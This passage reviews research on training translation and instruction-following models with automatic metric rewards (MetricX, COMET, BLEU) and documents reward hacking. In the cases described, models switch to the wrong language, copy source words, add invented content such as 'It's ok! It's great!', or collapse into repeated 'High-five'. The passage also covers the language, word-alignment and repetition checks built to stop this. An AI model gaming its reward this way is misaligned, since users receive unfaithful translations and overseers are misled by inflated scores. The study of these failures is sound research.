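The first check is a language detector. If the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25, whatever MetricX would have given. The second check compares words. A multilingual network finds pairs of source and output words that mean the same thing in context. With $k$ pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ output words, the alignment score is

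$$\frac{2k}{m+n},$$

which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in ROUGE-L. The full reward for an output in the right language is the MetricX score plus 20 times the alignment score. Suppose a 20-word source and a 20-word translation have 16 pairs, which gives an alignment score of 0.80. Ten invented words at the end lower it to 0.64 and cost 3.2 points of reward. In the gymnastics example, the invented clause had cost almost nothing.

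The word check let models earn reward by copying source words into the output, because a copied word pairs perfectly with itself. The language detector often missed sentences that mixed two languages in this way. Liu and colleagues added a second detector that finds foreign passages inside a sentence and removes them before the program counts the pairs.

They tested the parts on LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter model for about 100 languages. They scored outputs with xCOMET, another learned metric, and gave zero to any output in the wrong language. The last two columns cover translation from the main test languages.

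| Training | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language and word checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check alone brought the translations back into the right language, but BLEU stayed below its starting value and the outputs were much longer than the references. Adding the word check fixed both problems. The version without the word check would have ranked higher on xCOMET alone, even though it added material that wasn't in the source.

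In a separate comparison of weights for the word check, BLEU rose from 12.9 with no check to 19.7 at a weight of 20, then dropped to 16.7 at 25. MetricX got steadily worse over the same range. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by BLEU because training on learned metrics can inflate learned-metric scores. BLEU was a reasonable independent measure because the reward did not include it.

With all the checks in place, average BLEU over 1,414 language directions rose from 17.3 to 19.5 for LLaMAX and from 16.0 to 17.0 for Google's TranslateGemma. Annotators preferred the trained LLaMAX to the original by 42% to 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and by 51% to 10% for English–Kannada.

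Part of this gain doesn't require reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest combined reward, and trained LLaMAX on it by likelihood. This produced about 70% of the BLEU gain and about a third of the xCOMET gain. This method carries less risk of reward gaming because it trains only on outputs that the starting model already produces about once in 32 tries.

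### Repetition late in training

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company trained an openly available translator with seven billion parameters for 33 languages. The GRPO reward has three parts. The first two are a score from a large version of xCOMET and a quality score from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. The third uses word alignment to find technical terms and other key words, and measures how many of them the output shares with the reference. Tencent added the third part because a metric of overall meaning can miss a wrong term, much as COMET missed wrong numbers and names.

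The engineers found that models tended to repeat themselves in the later stages of training, which could make training collapse. They added a detector for repeated patterns and penalised outputs that contained them. They kept this penalty when they trained a second model, which merges six candidate translations into one.

Tencent reports that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at the 2025 WMT translation competition, so training on learned metrics can be part of building a very strong translator. The report gives no figures for repetition with and without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. But the penalty was needed because two quite different measures of quality, a trained metric and a general language model, were not enough to prevent repetition.

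### Rewarding text that is hard to translate

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lower a translation metric instead of raising it. The model rewrote English sentences to make translation systems fail, because modern systems do so well on standard test sets that the sets no longer reveal their weaknesses. Two fixed systems translated each rewrite into Italian, and a reference-free version of COMET scored the results. The main reward was five times the drop in that score, capped at 2.

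Four more rewards guarded against the obvious ways of cheating. One fell as the rewrite's length moved away from the original's, with a heavy penalty below half or above double the original length. Another added 0.5 if the rewrite was similar enough in meaning to the original and subtracted 0.5 if it wasn't. The other two came from a classifier of grammatical English and a program that counts grammar mistakes. In an earlier version, the meaning reward kept rising as the rewrite came closer to the original. The generator then changed almost nothing, and training collapsed sooner.

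For the first 2,000 steps, the method worked. The average COMET score fell from 0.63 to 0.48, and the rewrites were still varied and readable. A line predicting that Guinness would lose its cool this year, followed by "Cheers to that!", became "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" By step 2,500 the rewrite included the phrase "high-five to that", and by step 3,000 it was just "High-five" repeated seven times. In the outputs at step 3,500, the word "high" followed itself 1,965 times, while the most common word pair at step 2,000 occurred only 30 times.

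The published weights show how this could raise the total reward. For the Guinness line, the average COMET score of the two Italian translations was 0.57 for the original, 0.495 for the rewrite at step 2,000 and 0.265 for the string of high-fives. The difficulty reward therefore rose from about 0.4 to 1.5 between the two rewrites. Losing the meaning reward lowers the total by 0.8 after weighting, less than the gain. At seven words, the string of high-fives was also more than half the length of the 13-word original, so the heavy length penalty did not apply, although the ordinary length reward was lower than for a rewrite of about 13 words. The nonsense had the higher total reward unless the length reward and the two grammar rewards, after weighting, fell by more than about 0.35 combined.

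The safeguards failed because the researchers added them to a reward whose other terms could outweigh them. Liu and colleagues' language check replaces the rest of the reward when it finds a fault, so a high MetricX score can't offset the fault. A similar rule for meaning might have prevented the high-fives, though training could then have led the generator to produce nonsense that still passed the similarity measure.

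In another run, the difficulty estimator read only the English text, and the generator learned to join everything into very long sentences. The estimator rated these as harder, but the COMET score of their translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

Zogaj and colleagues kept the generator from step 2,000 after tracking its reward, grammar, naturalness and most common word pairs. Ten native German speakers then rated translations into German, a language not used in training. On a scale from 1 to 100, they gave translations of the original sentences 56.5 and translations of the rewrites 41.3. They also found the English of the rewrites less natural than that of the originals (60.0 compared with 67.1). A language model had rated the rewrites as more natural (87.2 compared with 82.0), but it was the same Llama model from which training had started, so it may have favoured its own style of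 English.

### Steadying a learned reward with BLEU

BLEU can also help a learned reward during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on Chinese–English video subtitles at the Chinese platform Bilibili. They first trained a reward network to score GPT-4o's translations above those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The network did so 99.5% of the time but was a poor reward, as was the Sudoku classifier that was right 99.3% of the time.

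During GRPO, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse. The final model did worse than one trained by maximum likelihood on GPT-4o's translations. It had learned to add content that wasn't in the source. For example, where a speaker in a video says that someone's flexibility is still OK, the model appended "It's ok! It's great!" The only mistakes in the reward network's training data were the starting model's, and they didn't include invented enthusiasm of this kind.

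Li and colleagues therefore alternated between training the two networks, as Wang and colleagues had done for stories. After each round of GRPO, they retrained the reward network on the generator's latest translations. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.13 for the starting model and 3.46 for the model trained on likelihood. After the three rounds of reward training, it was 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53. A reference-free COMET score rose in every round, including the third, when GPT-4o's rating fell.

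To steady the process, they also trained the reward network to predict the BLEU score of each translation against the stronger model's version. They never used BLEU itself as the reward. They thought a prediction would be less sensitive to errors in any single reference. On standard Chinese–English test data, BLEU rose from 29.5 to 32.9 and then 33.4 over the three rounds, and the COMET score also rose. Likelihood training reached a BLEU of 32.2.

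The evidence that including BLEU in the reward helps is suggestive at best, because the runs with and without it used different data. The decline on subtitles could have come from the informal language or from the GPT-4o translations used as references. A run on the subtitles with the BLEU prediction added would have shown whether its absence caused the decline. Rising BLEU is also weak evidence when the reward includes an estimate of BLEU.

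### Smaller translators that did not collapse

The failures in this section mostly involve general language models, but Garcia-Estrada and colleagues applied GRPO to a dedicated translation model, Meta's NLLB-200, in versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Like the systems of 2016, NLLB-200 has separate parts for processing the source and generating the translation. The reward was the average of a reference-free COMET score and the output of LaBSE, a network that measures whether two sentences in different languages mean the same thing. Training needed only English sentences, and about 500 were enough for reliable gains.

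Translation from English improved in all 13 languages tested, as measured by a metric that compares short runs of characters with a human reference. This metric was not part of the reward. The gains ranged from about 0.1 points to 5.0, and the largest were mostly in languages that the starting model translated badly. In a small test, human readers could notice the large gains but not the small ones.

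Neither part of this reward checks the output language, the same flaw that ruined LLaMAX. Wrong-language text can't have spread far, though, because an output in the wrong script would share almost no characters with the reference. One likely reason is that NLLB-200 has only learned to translate, so it seldom samples an English paraphrase that training could reinforce. Training also froze the original network and updated only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the generator can change.

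They suspect reward gaming in one case, Yoruba, where the larger model gained only 0.12 points on the character metric and fell slightly on a version of COMET that uses references. Before training, they had tested how well the reward ranked translations of known quality. For Yoruba, LaBSE alone did better than COMET, which was trained on few human ratings of under-represented languages. This kind of test is easy to run, and here it identified the language where trouble later appeared. It would not have caught the high-fives, since nobody would have included them among the test translations.

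### BLEU as a reward for general instructions

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in BLEU's favour. It used BLEU as the reward for training models to follow general instructions, such as answering a question or drafting a letter. Most researchers had long thought BLEU unsuitable for this task. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on many human choices between two answers.

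The first experiment measured how often BLEU agreed with users who had chosen between two chatbots' answers. On 889 prompts, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time when it compared each answer with five reference answers written by strong language models. An eight-billion-parameter reward model agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended on the quality of the references. With one reference from a strong model, it was above 72%, but with one from a very small model it fell to 60.9%, lower than always choosing the longer answer.

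Word overlap with the reference is more informative in this setting than it is for captions. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer had the same figure, 6.1 billion, and the same two language labels as the reference, while the worse one gave wrong figures.

For training, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The references were answers that came with the dataset, about half of them written by people. The table shows the trained models' average scores on four sets of difficult prompts, as graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

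| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Likelihood | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU achieved almost 90% of the reward model's gain for the larger Qwen model and about 60% for the smaller one, where the match is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Random rewards barely helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from the information in BLEU and not just from GRPO's effect on the output distribution.

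Two people compared the larger Qwen model's answers to 120 prompts after training on BLEU and after training with a reward model. Both were co-authors, but neither had seen any outputs beforehand. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, but even the second reader preferred the reward-model answer in only 47.5% of cases. The comparison showed no sign of the loss of readability that Paulus and colleagues found after training on ROUGE. An automatic check of individual claims also found the BLEU-trained answers more factual on two of three question sets and equally factual on the third.

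The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% and 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", and those trained on the reward model began 35% and 71% with "Sure!" The word "Certainly!" occurs in under 1% of the references, so it can't have raised BLEU much. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight preference already present in Qwen. If so, this is a harmless example of the drift towards a few favoured outputs seen with policy gradients since the translation experiments. The researchers removed these openings before showing the answers to the readers.

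### What differs from 2016

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The algorithm is the least convincing explanation, because GNMT already compared each sample with the average of a group, and models trained with GRPO also produced the wrong-language translations and the high-fives.

The starting model matters, because a modern language model gives very little probability to a sentence that ends in "with a", so training seldom samples one. But LLaMAX, also a modern language model, still ended up writing in the wrong language 92% of the time. Strong pre-training makes broken sentences rare, but it doesn't do the same for fluent sentences in the wrong language or fluent additions to a subtitle.

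BLEU's crudeness helps here, because an answer in the wrong language or on the wrong subject shares few word sequences with the reference and so scores almost nothing. A quality-estimation metric handles paraphrase far better but has no reference to check against. Having a reference isn't enough unless the metric also compares the words closely. BLEURT had a reference when it rewarded the hotel review.

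Older tricks, such as ending on a fragment, also gain less when answers are long. When a five-word caption had an eight-word reference, adding "on a" raised its BLEU score from 0.55 to 0.87. For a 200-word answer with a 203-word reference, two more words raise the brevity penalty's factor only from 0.985 to 0.995. The fragment then adds about 1% to the score, and there are better ways to raise it in training.

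The choice of task and examples also favoured BLEU. The training prompts were mostly writing tasks, and BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where one correct answer can take many forms. BLEU worked with randomly chosen prompts too, but it worked best with prompts on which the starting model scored low. Training was also short, at 1,250 updates (one pass through 5,000 prompts, four at a time). The high-fives took over between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and Tencent's models began repeating themselves late in training, so the experiments don't show whether BLEU would remain safe to train on over a longer run.

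The Qwen models had also had no instruction training, so they had plenty of room to improve, whereas GNMT had finished its likelihood training before its reward training began. The Llama run is the closest to GNMT's, because Chang and colleagues first trained Llama by likelihood on all 50,000 prompts. Rewarding it with BLEU then added 3.1 points, while continuing the likelihood training on the hard prompts instead added 4.1.
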